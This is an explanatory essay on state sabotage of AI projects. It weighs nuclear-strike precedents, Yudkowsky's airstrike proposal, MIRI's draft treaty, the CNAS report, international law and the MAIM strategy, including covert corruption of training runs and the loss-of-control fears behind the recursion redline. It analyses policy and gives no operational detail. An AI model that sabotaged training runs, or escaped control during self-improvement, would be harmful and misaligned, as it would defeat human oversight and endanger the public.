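In 2012, Fuhrmann and Kreps wrote that an attack on Iran was unlikely because Iran had never fought Israel or the United States in an open war. Israel and Iran exchanged direct strikes in 2024, so the condition they considered necessary was largely in place before the 2025 strikes. They also doubted that bombing would work, because Iran had many sites and might have hidden others. Spreading out its plants protected Iran less than they expected, since the attackers hit all three plants known to be working. Their worry about hidden sites has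 held up better, because inspectors still cannot say where the enriched uranium is.

Most proposals to sabotage AI projects concern the United States and China, which resemble the countries that escaped attack much more than they resemble Iraq or Syria. The only attack on a nuclear-armed state's facilities in Fuhrmann's survey occurred in 1991, when Iraq fired missiles at Dimona during a war and missed. A small country that hosted a forbidden data center and had no nuclear weapons or ally to protect it would be closer to Iraq's position.

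### When does a strike bring the bomb closer?

A strike that slows a nuclear program down can still lead to an earlier bomb if it persuades the government to try much harder. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government would need ten years to build a bomb at its current pace, or five if it made an all-out secret effort. If there is a 20 percent chance that it would make that effort without a strike, it would need an average of 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 10 = 9 years.

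A strike adds two years in either case, so the times become seven and twelve years. The result depends on how likely the all-out effort is after the strike.

| Chance of an all-out effort | Average time to a bomb | Change due to the strike | Chance of a bomb within 6 years | Chance of a bomb within 8 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, no strike | 9 years | – | 20% | 20% |
| 20%, after a strike | 11 years | +2 years | 0% | 20% |
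| 40%, after a strike | 10 years | +1 year | 0% | 40% |
| 60%, after a strike | 9 years | 0 | 0% | 60% |
| 90%, after a strike | 7.5 years | −1.5 years | 0% | 90% |

A strike brings the bomb closer on average if the increase in the chance of an all-out effort, multiplied by the years that effort saves, exceeds the delay from the strike. In this example, the strike causes a two-year delay and an all-out effort saves five years, so the strike brings the bomb closer if it raises the chance of an all-out effort by more than 40 percentage points. That may have happened in Iraq after 1981. Syria seems closer to a case in which the chance fell, so the attacker gained more than the damage alone would suggest.

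As the last two columns show, people can agree on these numbers and still disagree about the strike because they consider different time spans. An attacker that needs only six years, because it expects a change of government or a treaty by then, gains even if the strike makes an all-out effort certain. But if the attacker is looking eight years ahead, it loses if the strike makes that effort any more likely. Pollack's defense of the Osirak raid uses the shorter time span.

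A strike is also less likely to backfire in this way when the target is already doing all it can. If the chance of an all-out effort was 80 percent beforehand, a strike could raise it by at most 20 points. That would speed up the program by one year on average, which is less than the two years the strike gained. If the program was half-hearted, the chance could rise much more, so a strike would be more likely to backfire. Early programs are often half-hearted, which complicates Kreps and Fuhrmann's finding that early strikes delay programs most.

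Michael Eisenstadt, an analyst at the Washington Institute for Near East Policy, accepts that Iran would probably try to rebuild in secret after an attack. He argues that more strikes and covert action may be necessary in the following months and years. In the last row of the table, a second strike that delayed the secret effort by two more years would make up for the lost year and a half only if the attacker had at least an 83 percent chance of finding the right site. Even in 1991, American planners did not find all of Iraq's sites.

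## Who has called for force against rogue data centers, and would it be legal?

In March 2023 the American AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky called for a worldwide halt to large AI training runs and wrote that governments should be ready to enforce it with airstrikes. Colleagues at the institute he cofounded have since written the idea into a draft international agreement. In August 2026 a Washington think tank separately recommended that the United States rehearse how it might stop China from building AGI.

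Current international law would permit little of the proposed force. A state may use force if the UN Security Council authorizes it, or in self-defense against an armed attack. Training a dangerous model does not fit the usual meaning of an armed attack.

### Yudkowsky's proposal

Yudkowsky made the proposal in a TIME essay responding to an open letter that asked AI companies for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. He did not sign the letter because he expected superhuman AI built with anything like current methods to kill everyone, and he thought six months was far too short to prevent that.

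He wanted an indefinite moratorium with no exceptions for governments or militaries. Governments would shut down large clusters of AI chips, track every chip sold, and lower the limit on training as algorithms improved. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike." He wrote that they should fear a war less than a violation of the moratorium, and that nuclear-armed members should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange.

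Some readers accused Yudkowsky of calling for violence, or even for nuclear strikes. He answered in two notes over the next two days. He wrote that he was proposing a treaty, that every effective treaty rests on force, and that honest advocates should admit this. He said the strikes would use conventional weapons, and the nuclear risk he meant was that the target might retaliate. He also wanted treaty members to announce their intentions well in advance, because he thinks both world wars began when governments had not made clear what they would fight over.

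Yudkowsky returned to the subject in 2026, after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, he argues that people can predict and avoid force that states use under known rules, but cannot predict private attacks. He adds that private attacks would not work anyway, because if someone ruined one AI company, its competitors would buy its chips and research would continue.

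His new example is North Korea, which he says has about 50 nuclear bombs. He says that if it stole chips and built an unmonitored data center, the United States and China should tell it to shut the site down or they will destroy it with conventional weapons. He doubts that North Korea would respond with a nuclear attack, but he would go ahead with the strike even at that risk.

This distinction is a good answer to the charge that Yudkowsky encourages private violence, but it does not make the airstrikes legal. By "lawful" force he means force that states use predictably and under announced rules, and a coalition could bomb a country this way and still violate the UN Charter. In 2023 Yudkowsky agreed with critics that most treaties bind only the states that sign them, and he called a policy of striking outsiders "extraordinary." He cited Israel's raid on Osirak as a precedent, writing that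 without it Iraq might well have had nuclear weapons when it invaded Kuwait. The evidence that the raid delayed Iraq is weak, and the raid is an even worse legal precedent because the Security Council unanimously condemned it.

### What MIRI's draft would let members do

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), expanded the argument in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In an online supplement, *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, they predict that leaders who expected their own children to die would keep to a treaty and help enforce it. But some governments might not be convinced, so the treaty would need real monitoring and enforcement. The book's website has an annotated example, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty*.

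In November 2025, four MIRI researchers published a very similar text in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). They offer it as an illustration and do not expect governments to adopt it soon. The United States and China would lead the coalition and form its Executive Council. Members would ban any training run that used more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. They would also move every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, into monitored buildings.

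Sixteen H100s running at half their rated speed would take about four years to reach the banned amount of computation, while a data center with 100,000 of them would take less than six hours.

Article XII of the draft allows a member to take "Protective Actions" when it has credible evidence that any state or other actor, member or not, is pursuing superintelligence or imminently intends to. The listed actions include cyber sabotage, the seizure of chips, and military attacks on AI hardware and facilities. The attackers of Iran's nuclear program also killed many researchers. The draft does not mention targeting researchers, but the words "such as" show that the list is not exhaustive.

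The article also sets limits. Except in emergencies, members should first try sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. They must keep the action proportionate and reduce harm to civilians where practical. They may not use it to take territory or overthrow a government, and must publicly explain what they attacked and what would make them stop.

| | Member | State that has left | State that never joined |
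|---|---|---|---|
| Large clusters of AI chips | Allowed under monitoring | Must surrender or disable them before leaving | Members deny it access |
| Inspections | Must open a suspected site within 24 hours of the council's call | Must cooperate during its 12 months' notice | No duty to admit inspectors, but members may spy on it |
| Other states may attack a suspected superintelligence project | Yes | Yes | Yes |
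| Agreed to such attacks | Yes | Yes, when it joined | No |

The draft therefore goes much further than the NPT. Scher and colleagues say this is deliberate, because the world has survived the nuclear arsenals that states built outside the NPT but, in their view, would not survive a single superintelligence. The draft states the threat of force openly, unlike many treaties, because Scher and colleagues believe that a clear threat deters better and that written limits make abuse less likely.

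Two provisions make force easier to use than the phrase "last resort" suggests. Under the first, any AI development that exceeds the limits without permission "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence." DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, used about four times the training limit but was nowhere near superintelligent. A country that repeated that training run after the agreement took effect would be assumed to be trying to build a superintelligence. An attacker would still have to show that force was necessary and proportionate, but not that the model was dangerous.

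The second concerns who decides. Any member may act on its own judgment, and the Executive Council reviews the action afterward. Because the council decides by consensus, the United States or China could probably block a finding against itself. The draft's deadlines may also be too long to restrain a member that wants to act quickly. A member accused of cheating has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. A large data center could pass the training limit in an afternoon, so a fearful government could call almost any large violation an emergency.

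### The CNAS report and its coverage

Jacob Stokes, a former Obama administration official, wrote *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington. He assumes AGI is close or already exists and asks how it would affect competition between the United States and China. He proposes no treaty or halt. He is concerned mainly with the balance of power, though he also considers the danger of losing control of AGI. He thinks AGI would not automatically bring its owner geopolitical dominance.

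One of his nine recommendations is that the US government hold an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. Another is that the government prepare to copy or steal the technology if China gets it first. He also recommends talks with China.

In the report, Stokes writes that a country that had fallen behind could sabotage the leader's systems by infiltration or cyberattack (quoted in Wilkins, 2026, *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*). He also considers bombing the data centers, but calls this the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war, according to a French article, *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager* (2026). At an online event on 3 September, Stokes said that the Pentagon, the National Security Agency and others should start working out what intelligence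 they would need to justify such measures.

Some of the coverage turned this into a call to attack. WinFuture's *Irrer Vorschlag* ("insane proposal," 2026) said in its headline that the United States should bomb China's AGI data centers. The Chinese news site Guancha reported that an American think tank had proposed attacking them, as did a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents, OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026). CNAS did not mention strikes when it promoted the report in its newsletter, *Sharper* (2026).

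Wilkins's headline, that it was time to "consider" strikes, is closer to what Stokes wrote. The people running an exercise could well conclude that bombing would be a mistake. But Stokes treats an unprovoked attack on China as an option worth preparing for, and critics were entitled to object to that. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, said striking data centers because of how someone might use them later would be "the height of recklessness."

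### What the UN Charter allows

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states from using or threatening force against each other. The Charter allows two main exceptions. The Security Council may authorize force against a threat to the peace, and Article 51 preserves the right of self-defense "if an armed attack occurs."

A coalition would have the strongest legal case for using force if the UN Security Council approved it. The council has wide freedom to decide what threatens the peace, and its decisions bind all UN members, including those that have joined no AI agreement. But a resolution needs nine of fifteen votes and no veto from the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France. A coalition led by the United States and China might get a resolution against North Korea if Russia did not block it. It could not get one against Russia, the holdout in one of Yudkowsky's 2023 examples, and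 the United States could not get one against China.

Without the council's authorization, an attacker would have to claim self-defense. Some lawyers read Article 51 literally and think a state must wait until it is attacked. Many others, and a number of governments, also accept self-defense against an attack that is about to happen. They usually cite a dispute over the *Caroline*, an American steamer that had carried supplies to rebels in Canada. In 1837 British forces crossed the Niagara River and burned the ship. Daniel Webster, the US secretary of state, later told Britain that it had to show a need for self-defense that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation." Britain also had to show that it had used no more force than that need required.

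Few preventive strikes could pass this test, since governments usually deliberate about them for months. Scher and colleagues call the actions in their draft "pre-emptive," but most would be preventive.

Under the ban on threats, a threat of force is illegal if the force itself would be, as the International Court of Justice explained in a 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons. Yudkowsky wants the great powers to warn holdouts plainly so that nobody starts a war by mistake. This is sensible as diplomacy, but the warning would be illegal if the airstrike would be. The exercise Stokes recommends avoids this problem because a government may lawfully plan for a war it has not threatened.

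### How governments reacted to earlier strikes

The clearest ruling on a preventive strike is still Security Council Resolution 487, adopted on 19 June 1981, twelve days after the raid on Osirak. Israel had argued that it acted in self-defense, but all fifteen council members, including the United States, voted to condemn the attack as a "clear violation of the Charter of the United Nations." They said Iraq was entitled to compensation and called on Israel to open its own nuclear facilities to the IAEA, but they imposed no sanctions.

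The members had different reasons. The British ambassador applied the *Caroline* test and found no instant or overwhelming need for self-defense. The American ambassador, Jeane Kirkpatrick, said her government objected only because Israel had not exhausted peaceful means. By her reasoning, a preventive strike might be legal once diplomacy had failed.

The UN Security Council took no action after Israel destroyed the Syrian reactor in 2007. Israel stayed silent about the strike, so other governments had no legal defense to accept or reject. Some writers still see the council's inaction as a sign that governments had come to tolerate such strikes. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, did criticize Israel for bombing the site before inspectors could examine it.

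Israel justified its 2025 attack on Iran by arguing that the two countries were already in an armed conflict and that it had to act before it lost the chance. The United States told the Security Council that it had acted in collective self-defense, to destroy Iran's ability to enrich uranium. Russia and China condemned the attacks. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, shared the aim of keeping Iran from getting a bomb but said the American strikes had no legal basis. NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, disagreed that the strikes broke international law, and the G7 countries affirmed Israel's right to defend itself. The Security Council did not condemn the attacks, and the United States could have vetoed any resolution that did.

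Governments have thus become less united against preventive strikes since 1981. Customary law can change when states behave differently and accept the new behavior as legal, so this trend slightly strengthens the legal case for a future strike on a data center. But many governments still call preventive strikes illegal, and Western support for the 2025 attacks owed a lot to Iran's breach of its safeguards agreement and its earlier fighting with Israel. A country that trained a large model without having joined any AI agreement would not have breached a commitment as Iran did.

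### Would an AI treaty make the strikes legal?

Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to it. Non-members therefore could not violate the agreement MIRI has drafted, although Article XII refers to them acting "in violation of" it. Members would promise not to treat each other's Protective Actions as aggression. A non-member that was attacked, and any ally outside the agreement, would have made no such promise and could claim the right of self-defense.

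The precedents that Scher and colleagues list for Article XII don't fill this gap. They cite the sanctions, Stuxnet attack and 2025 strikes against Iran, and the inspections and bombing of Iraq in the 1990s. Both countries belonged to the NPT. They cite North Korea as a state that left a treaty, but the Security Council responded to its 2006 nuclear test with sanctions, not force.

The draft agreement would do more to justify attacks on its own members, since a state can consent to the use of force on its territory. The African Union's founding treaty, for example, lets the organization intervene in a member state to stop genocide, war crimes or crimes against humanity. The union's assembly has to decide on the intervention, whereas any one member could act under MIRI's draft. Lawyers also disagree about whether such advance consent still holds if the government objects when the troops arrive.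 The UN Charter overrides any treaty that conflicts with it, so a member that had changed its mind would have a serious argument that an attack was illegal, and a state that had left the agreement would have a stronger one.

The coalition also could not safely solve the problem by threatening holdouts with force until they joined, because the Vienna Convention makes a treaty void if one side obtained it by illegally threatening force. Sanctions and withholding chips would not usually count as force, so they are legally much safer forms of pressure.

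If nearly every country joined, the rule might eventually become customary law and bind the rest, except perhaps those that had objected from the start. Those objectors are the countries the coalition would most need to bind.

### Is building a superintelligence an attack?

Scher and colleagues base their legal case on Article 51. They argue that a superintelligence built anywhere would threaten every country, that it could arrive too quickly for anyone to wait until the danger was obvious, and that it might be impossible to stop once it existed. On this view, countries' last chance to defend themselves comes before the system is finished.

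Some lawyers have already relaxed the *Caroline* test in this direction. The *Tallinn Manual*, an influential but nonbinding study of how international law applies to cyber operations, reports that most of its experts thought a state could act in its last window of opportunity. The enemy must be clearly committed to an armed attack, and the state must be about to lose its chance to defend itself.

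A data center about to train a superintelligence might meet the second condition, but it would usually fail the first because its owner would not be planning an attack. MIRI's researchers mostly fear that developers will lose control of their systems by accident. An accident can kill as many people as a war, but it is not an armed attack, even if it harms neighboring countries as a reactor meltdown can.

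The argument is stronger against a government that plans to use a superintelligence to disarm or conquer its rivals. The attacker would need good evidence of the plan and a reason to think it would succeed. A commentary from LawAI, an institute that studies law and AI, gives reasons to doubt, as Fearon does, that AGI could disarm a nuclear power. America's submarines are hidden in a vast ocean and its nuclear weapons are not connected to any network, though AI might find a way into the systems that transmit launch orders. A country that could still retaliate with nuclear weapons would struggle to claim that it was losing its last chance to defend itself.

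Advocates can answer that a rule is bad if it protects a project that may kill everyone. Scher and colleagues consider even a 10 percent chance of extinction unacceptable. A 1 percent chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, about as many as died in the Second World War. But a government could use this arithmetic to start a very large war on slight suspicion. The law requires an imminent attack partly to prevent that, because governments judge their own suspicions badly, as the United States did in Iraq in 2003. Yudkowsky would reduce this danger by having the great powers agree on the rule beforehand. MIRI's draft gives up some of that protection by letting each member decide alone when to act.

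Another legal defense, necessity, suits accidents better. A state may plead it if it broke a rule because it had no other way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger. In 1967 the tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground off Cornwall and began to spill oil. Britain bombed the wreck to burn off the remaining oil, although the ship was registered in Liberia and lay outside British waters, and no government protested. A runaway AI would be a far greater danger than an oil spill, but bombing a building in another country is very different from bombing an abandoned ship at sea. The modern rule, set out by the UN's International Law Commission, does not allow necessity to excuse violations of the most basic norms, and most lawyers count the ban on aggression among those norms.

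### When is a data center a legal target?

Once a war has begun, different rules determine what each side may attack, regardless of who started it. Under a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, an attacker may strike an object only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and its destruction offers a definite military advantage. The attacker must also call off the strike if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with that advantage.

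Iran tested these rules on 2 March 2026, when its drones hit Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. The Intercept (2026) called this the first deliberate attack on private data centers in military history. *In the Line of Fire* (Hickey, Glick and colleagues, 2026) reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guards asserted that the sites supported the enemy's military and intelligence work. If they did, the sites could have been legal targets even though a private company owned them. But the attack also disrupted banks and payments, and the law would have required Iran to weigh that harm in advance. Defense.info points out that putting military and commercial work in the same building therefore creates a legal risk for the commercial customers.

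A data center that trains AI is a harder case, because the model has no military use until it is finished. But the law considers an object's intended future use, so a site where an army is training a model to plan its attacks could qualify as a legal target. A site where a company is training a general-purpose assistant probably could not, unless the attacker knew that the armed forces meant to use the result. The United States takes a broader view than most countries and counts some industries that sustain an enemy's war effort as legal targets. If it applied that view to Chinese data centers, it would have little basis for objecting when China applied it to American ones.

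These rules are an especially poor fit for strikes meant to prevent a loss of control over AI. Destroying a dangerous model might benefit all of humanity, including the model's owner, but that is not obviously a military advantage over an enemy.

### When does a cyberattack count as force?

The draft agreement and Stokes's report both mention cyber sabotage, which is easier to defend legally than bombing. The *Tallinn Manual* compares a cyberattack's scale and effects with those of ordinary weapons. An operation that kills people or physically destroys property normally counts as force. The manual's experts agreed that Stuxnet was a use of force because it broke centrifuges, but they were divided over whether it was also an armed attack, which would have let Iran respond with force.

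By that standard, malware that made a data center's chips overheat and burn out would be a use of force. Governments disagree about malware that secretly spoiled a training run but left the machines intact, even if the owner lost a billion dollars. Some would call it force, and others would call it illegal interference or a violation of sovereignty, which are less serious breaches. Copying a model's weights, as Stokes recommends preparing to do, would be espionage. International law has no general ban on espionage, although nearly every country punishes the spies it catches.

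The classification also affects what the victim may do. In a 1986 case between Nicaragua and the United States, the International Court of Justice held that only the gravest uses of force are armed attacks. Under that ruling, if a rival secretly sabotaged a country's training run, the country could demand compensation or retaliate by peaceful means, but could not bomb the rival. The United States has never accepted this distinction. It holds that any illegal use of force can justify self-defense, so it might claim the right to bomb China in response to sabotage that China considered too minor to start a war.

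## How is mutual assured AI malfunction supposed to work?

Under mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), each country refrains from trying to build a superintelligence alone because it expects its rivals to sabotage the attempt. The proposal comes from *Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by three Americans: Dan Hendrycks, director of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. MAIM needs no treaty, whereas Yudkowsky and MIRI want a treaty first and force against anyone who defies it. MAIM's most likely targets are the countries closest to superintelligence, the United States and China.

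### Why would rivals sabotage each other's projects?

The Center for AI Safety's *Superintelligence Strategy*, a newsletter issue named after the paper, describes how a superintelligence would threaten its builder's rivals whether or not the builder kept control of it. The builder could use the system to overpower them, or lose control of it and endanger every state. Rivals have a reason to stop the project in either case, so they don't have to agree on which is more likely. Even a government that dismisses the idea of runaway AI might want to sabotage a foreign project.

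Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that a state with superhuman AI scientists could develop new weapons of all kinds faster than anyone else, so the danger from a controlled superintelligence does not depend on any one weapon. In a podcast interview, *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), Hendrycks gave examples that would undo nuclear deterrence, such as finding submarines or shooting down most of an enemy's missiles. Fearon doubts that AI could do these things, but a rival would have to bet that he is right. The rival would also face Fearon's own commitment problem, because it could not rely on a promise to use a superintelligence peacefully. Hendrycks and Khoja think such a promise from the United States would not reassure Russia, for instance.

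The next premise is that AI projects are easy to damage. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, the data centers are too big and give off too much heat to be easily built underground, security at most companies is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A developer could fix some of these weaknesses, but only slowly, and doing so would set back its research. How long an attack would delay a project is disputed.

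If sabotage is that easy, a threatened state can use it instead of going to war. In the hypothetical example of two states dividing a stake, the declining state attacked because it could not trust its rival to keep a 60–40 split after gaining a new weapon. If the declining state could easily sabotage the weapon every time its rival tried to build it, the shift in power would never happen, and the split would last without depending on the rival's promise.

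But the sabotage would have to be reliable. Suppose the rising state must spend 1 on an attempt to build the weapon. If nobody stops the attempt, the state gets 8.5 (0.4 this year, plus 90 percent of the stake from next year on) instead of the 4 it would get from the split. The attempt is worthwhile if it has more than a 22 percent chance of succeeding, so the sabotage has to work about 78 percent of the time. This helps explain why much of the proposal is about keeping AI projects easy to observe and sabotage.

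### Does MAIM already exist?

In their paper, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say the leading AI powers are already in a state of MAIM, and they advise governments to make it more stable.

They have not described MAIM consistently. In *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, published in TIME the same week as the paper, Hendrycks and Schmidt wrote that they expected MAIM to "become the default regime" as nations recognized the possibility. Two weeks later, Hendrycks told a podcast interviewer that he was describing "where the world might be at later," and that he did not think China had been considering the idea.

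A modest version of the description is probably true. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that intelligence agencies spy on foreign technology and military hackers prepare attacks on it even when little is at stake, because that is their job. Foreign governments are also paying attention to American AI. *We're all going to die?* (Gunitsky, 2026) reports that China's state security minister wrote in September 2026 that American AI posed serious risks to Chinese infrastructure. But a complaint about what American AI might do to China's networks is little evidence of whether China would sabotage an American project.

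MAIM can deter a rival only if leaders have decided not to let it build a superintelligence and the rival knows they have. There is little public evidence of this. In September 2026, Stokes urged American agencies to start working out what intelligence they would need to justify attacking a rival's AI project, so he evidently thought they had not started. Iran hit Amazon's data centers in 2026, but during a war and because it believed they were doing work for its enemies. A reader of the Center's newsletter asked why America's adversaries apparently had not sabotaged its AI projects if superintelligence was as close as the paper implied, and suggested that they expected to keep up by spying. Hendrycks would presumably answer that most leaders did not yet take superintelligence seriously.

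In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, the editor who recommended it to other readers complained that it presented things its authors wanted as inevitable, as if to create a self-fulfilling prophecy. The complaint is fair, but such a prophecy can fulfill itself, because a state that believes its rivals will sabotage its project may decide not to start. Hendrycks said he wanted the idea to be "lying around" when leaders began to worry about AI. The Center for AI Safety's action fund, its advocacy arm, has since urged policymakers to adopt the strategy.

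The case for MAIM as a policy depends heavily on whether it correctly describes how rivals would behave without it. Hendrycks and Khoja say that many objections to MAIM, such as the danger of attacking on bad intelligence, apply to any race for superintelligence. If rivals are going to sabotage each other anyway, the right comparison is with unplanned sabotage, and MAIM's rules and warnings look like an improvement. But if they would otherwise have left each other's data centers alone, a government that built up its cyber weapons and announced what it would attack could create the danger it was trying to manage.

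### What are the steps of the escalation ladder?

MAIM's escalation ladder, a series of increasingly severe hostile steps, begins with espionage. Spying does no direct harm to an AI project, but a state needs it to judge how far a rival has got and when to take the next step. Hendrycks thinks American AI companies are "basically an open book" to China, and wants the United States to get better at spying on foreign projects.

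The second step is covert sabotage, in which hackers or insiders interfere with a model's training so that the model turns out worse than its developers expected. Stuxnet is the obvious precedent. It broke centrifuges at Natanz, and the managers there blamed their own staff. Their mistake helped keep the attack secret, but a government that doesn't suspect sabotage can't take it as a warning, so the attack may delay a project without deterring the government behind it.

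Open cyberattacks come next. They might shut down a data center or cut off its electricity, and the victim would know it was deliberate. Kinetic strikes on the data centers are the next step up. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang write that some leaders may consider these if everything else fails, but that they are "likely unnecessary." In the interview with Frazier and colleagues, Hendrycks called them "pretty needless," because disabling the power supply would be enough.

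At the top of the ladder, "under dire circumstances," states may threaten assets unrelated to AI or widen the conflict. On the lower steps, the attacker tries to make the project fail, which is deterrence by denial. Threatening a rival's other assets is deterrence by punishment, as in ordinary nuclear deterrence.

Hendrycks and Khoja want states to escalate gradually, so that each step signals growing alarm and gives the rival a chance to stop. A rival that kept going would have to put money and effort into protecting its project, which would slow its research even if nobody attacked. If it fortified its data centers and refused to negotiate, other states would have "ample confirmation" of its hostile intentions and could consider "sober next steps." Hendrycks and Khoja do not name those steps, but most of the options left by then are military.

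### Why is intelligence recursion the main redline?

A redline is an announced or understood limit that is meant to bring a response if crossed. The main redline in MAIM is intelligence recursion, which Hendrycks and Khoja define as "fully autonomous AI research and development," in which AI systems design their successors. They distinguish it from research that people do with AI assistance.

They chose it partly because it could turn a small lead into a decisive one. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, two critics of MAIM, doubt that either the United States or China could gain an overwhelming advantage, because the two are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a few months could be enough if the leader started a recursion first.

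Hendrycks has illustrated this with rough numbers, starting from a guess that OpenAI had about 200 researchers. A company with an AI that could do research as well as they can might run 100,000 copies of it, each working 100 times as fast as a person. That would be equivalent to 10 million researchers, 50,000 times the original number, and they could do in about ten minutes the thinking that the 200 would do in a year. Real progress would be much slower, because researchers also have to run experiments, and the company could not copy its chips the way it copies the AI. But even a small fraction of that speed-up could leave a rival several months behind with no chance of catching up.

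The other reason for the redline is that developers are most likely to lose control during a recursion, when people no longer check each step. Even the developer's allies would then have cause for alarm.

The proposal also leaves most AI work alone. Hendrycks expects companies and countries to keep competing in robots, chips and drones. The paper leaves open a later recursion, but says it should happen only with careful preparation and oversight, and without pressure from competitors. Hendrycks added that other states might accept a recursion if they were sure to share its benefits or if several countries ran it together.

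Hendrycks and Khoja concede that a threshold such as "AGI" would be too vague to work as a redline, but they deny that a redline has to be exact. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response. They haven't said how destructive it would have to be, yet no one has taken down the American power grid. But a company could hand over its research to AI gradually and in private, which would be harder to notice than a power failure. MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ operations is cruder, since it would also cover harmless models, but inspectors could check it by counting chips and the hours they run.

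The redline also has to leave enough time to act. David Abecassis, one of the MIRI researchers who wrote the draft agreement, argues that a recursion could reach superintelligence within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put it at months to years. If Abecassis is right, they would want an earlier redline, which states could set once they could better observe each other's projects.

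American companies may be the first to reach this redline. Hendrycks and Khoja write that most of the leading ones are planning for a recursion. In November 2026, more than 1,000 people signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which accuses Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI while warning of its dangers. Its introduction describes Anthropic's rivals as part of the same race. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Hendrycks's own organization led the effort. If this account of the companies is correct, MAIM predicts that China will sabotage them unless the United States restrains them first.

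### What would make MAIM more stable?

Hendrycks and his coauthors first want governments to talk about the escalation ladder. If both sides know in advance what each step means, neither should mistake a cyberattack on a data center for the start of a general war. They also want regular discussions of the redlines, which will move as the technology changes.

Rival states would build large data centers far from cities. Hendrycks borrows this idea from the nuclear strategy of city avoidance, in which each side aims its weapons at the other's military bases rather than its population. If a data center shares a power plant with a city, an attacker that disables the plant also cuts power to homes and hospitals. An attack on a remote site with its own power supply would harm fewer people. That makes the threat more credible, because the attacker has less reason to hold back, but it also makes an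 actual attack more tempting.

The proposal also recommends that governments protect AI projects against terrorists and disloyal employees, but not try to make them secure against a superpower. Hendrycks thinks protection against a superpower would take many years and make American companies less competitive. It would also be destabilizing, because a rival that could no longer sabotage a project quietly would have to choose between accepting it and bombing it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns of the same outcome if developers became very resistant to cyberattacks and only missiles were left. Under this recommendation, a government would have to leave its most valuable technology partly exposed and trust its rivals to do the same.

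The last group of measures would let rivals check on each other openly instead of relying on spies. Hendrycks and Khoja mention technology to verify where chips are and AI systems to help inspect data centers. An AI inspector could in principle report only whether a site had broken the rules, without revealing the developer's secrets. Hendrycks cites the Open Skies Treaty, whose members let each other's unarmed observation planes fly over their territory. The treaty is a mixed precedent because the United States left it in 2020 and Russia in 2021.

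Inspections under MAIM would also have the problem that Iran raised in November 2026, when it argued that the IAEA's findings could guide further attacks. Under MAIM, guiding attacks would be partly the purpose of inspections. A state that showed inspectors where its chips were would reassure its rivals but also give them a list of targets. Two equally exposed states might both accept this, but a weaker state might prefer to hide its chips.

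### How does MAIM differ from MAD?

Hendrycks chose the name MAIM to recall mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which each nuclear power can destroy the other even if attacked first. Both depend on each side being vulnerable to the other, but they work differently.

| | MAD | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers action | A nuclear attack | A rival's project that seems close to superintelligence, above all an intelligence recursion |
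| What the response destroys | The attacker's cities and armed forces | The AI project, by spoiling its training or disabling its data centers |
| Is retaliation needed? | Yes, the threat of it is what deters | No, the sabotage stops the project directly |
| Is attribution needed? | Yes, the victim must know whom to hit | No, the project fails even if nobody learns who sabotaged it |
| What a state has to detect | Incoming missiles or nuclear explosions | Progress inside a rival's laboratories |
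| How long it must last | As long as rivals have large nuclear arsenals | "Some years," until states can agree on verified limits |

The entries on retaliation and attribution follow a September 2025 essay that Hendrycks and Khoja wrote to answer critics. They describe MAIM as a form of preemption, comparable to American action against Iran's nuclear program, and say it is a mistake to judge it as a threat of retaliation. Yet six months earlier, Hendrycks and Schmidt had written in TIME that a rival's destabilizing project must "provoke retaliation." The later version is clearer, because a rival that trains a model has not attacked anyone, so there is nothing to retaliate for.

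The sabotage would be preventive, as the attacks on Iran were, because an unfinished superintelligence is not an imminent attack. Calling it "preemption" is misleading even if Hendrycks and Khoja are right that rivals would see one state's sole possession of a superintelligence as an imminent threat to their existence.

The comparison with Iran is also limited because the threat of sabotage is supposed to be mutual. The United States and China could each try to sabotage the other's AI projects, but Iran had no comparable way to stop the American nuclear program, and it accepted no limits in exchange for American ones. Russia's position would be closer to America's in 2025, because it has little chance of building a superintelligence first and so has no leading project to lose. Hendrycks and Khoja worry that Russia might even prefer a preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals'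 projects or stealing their models.

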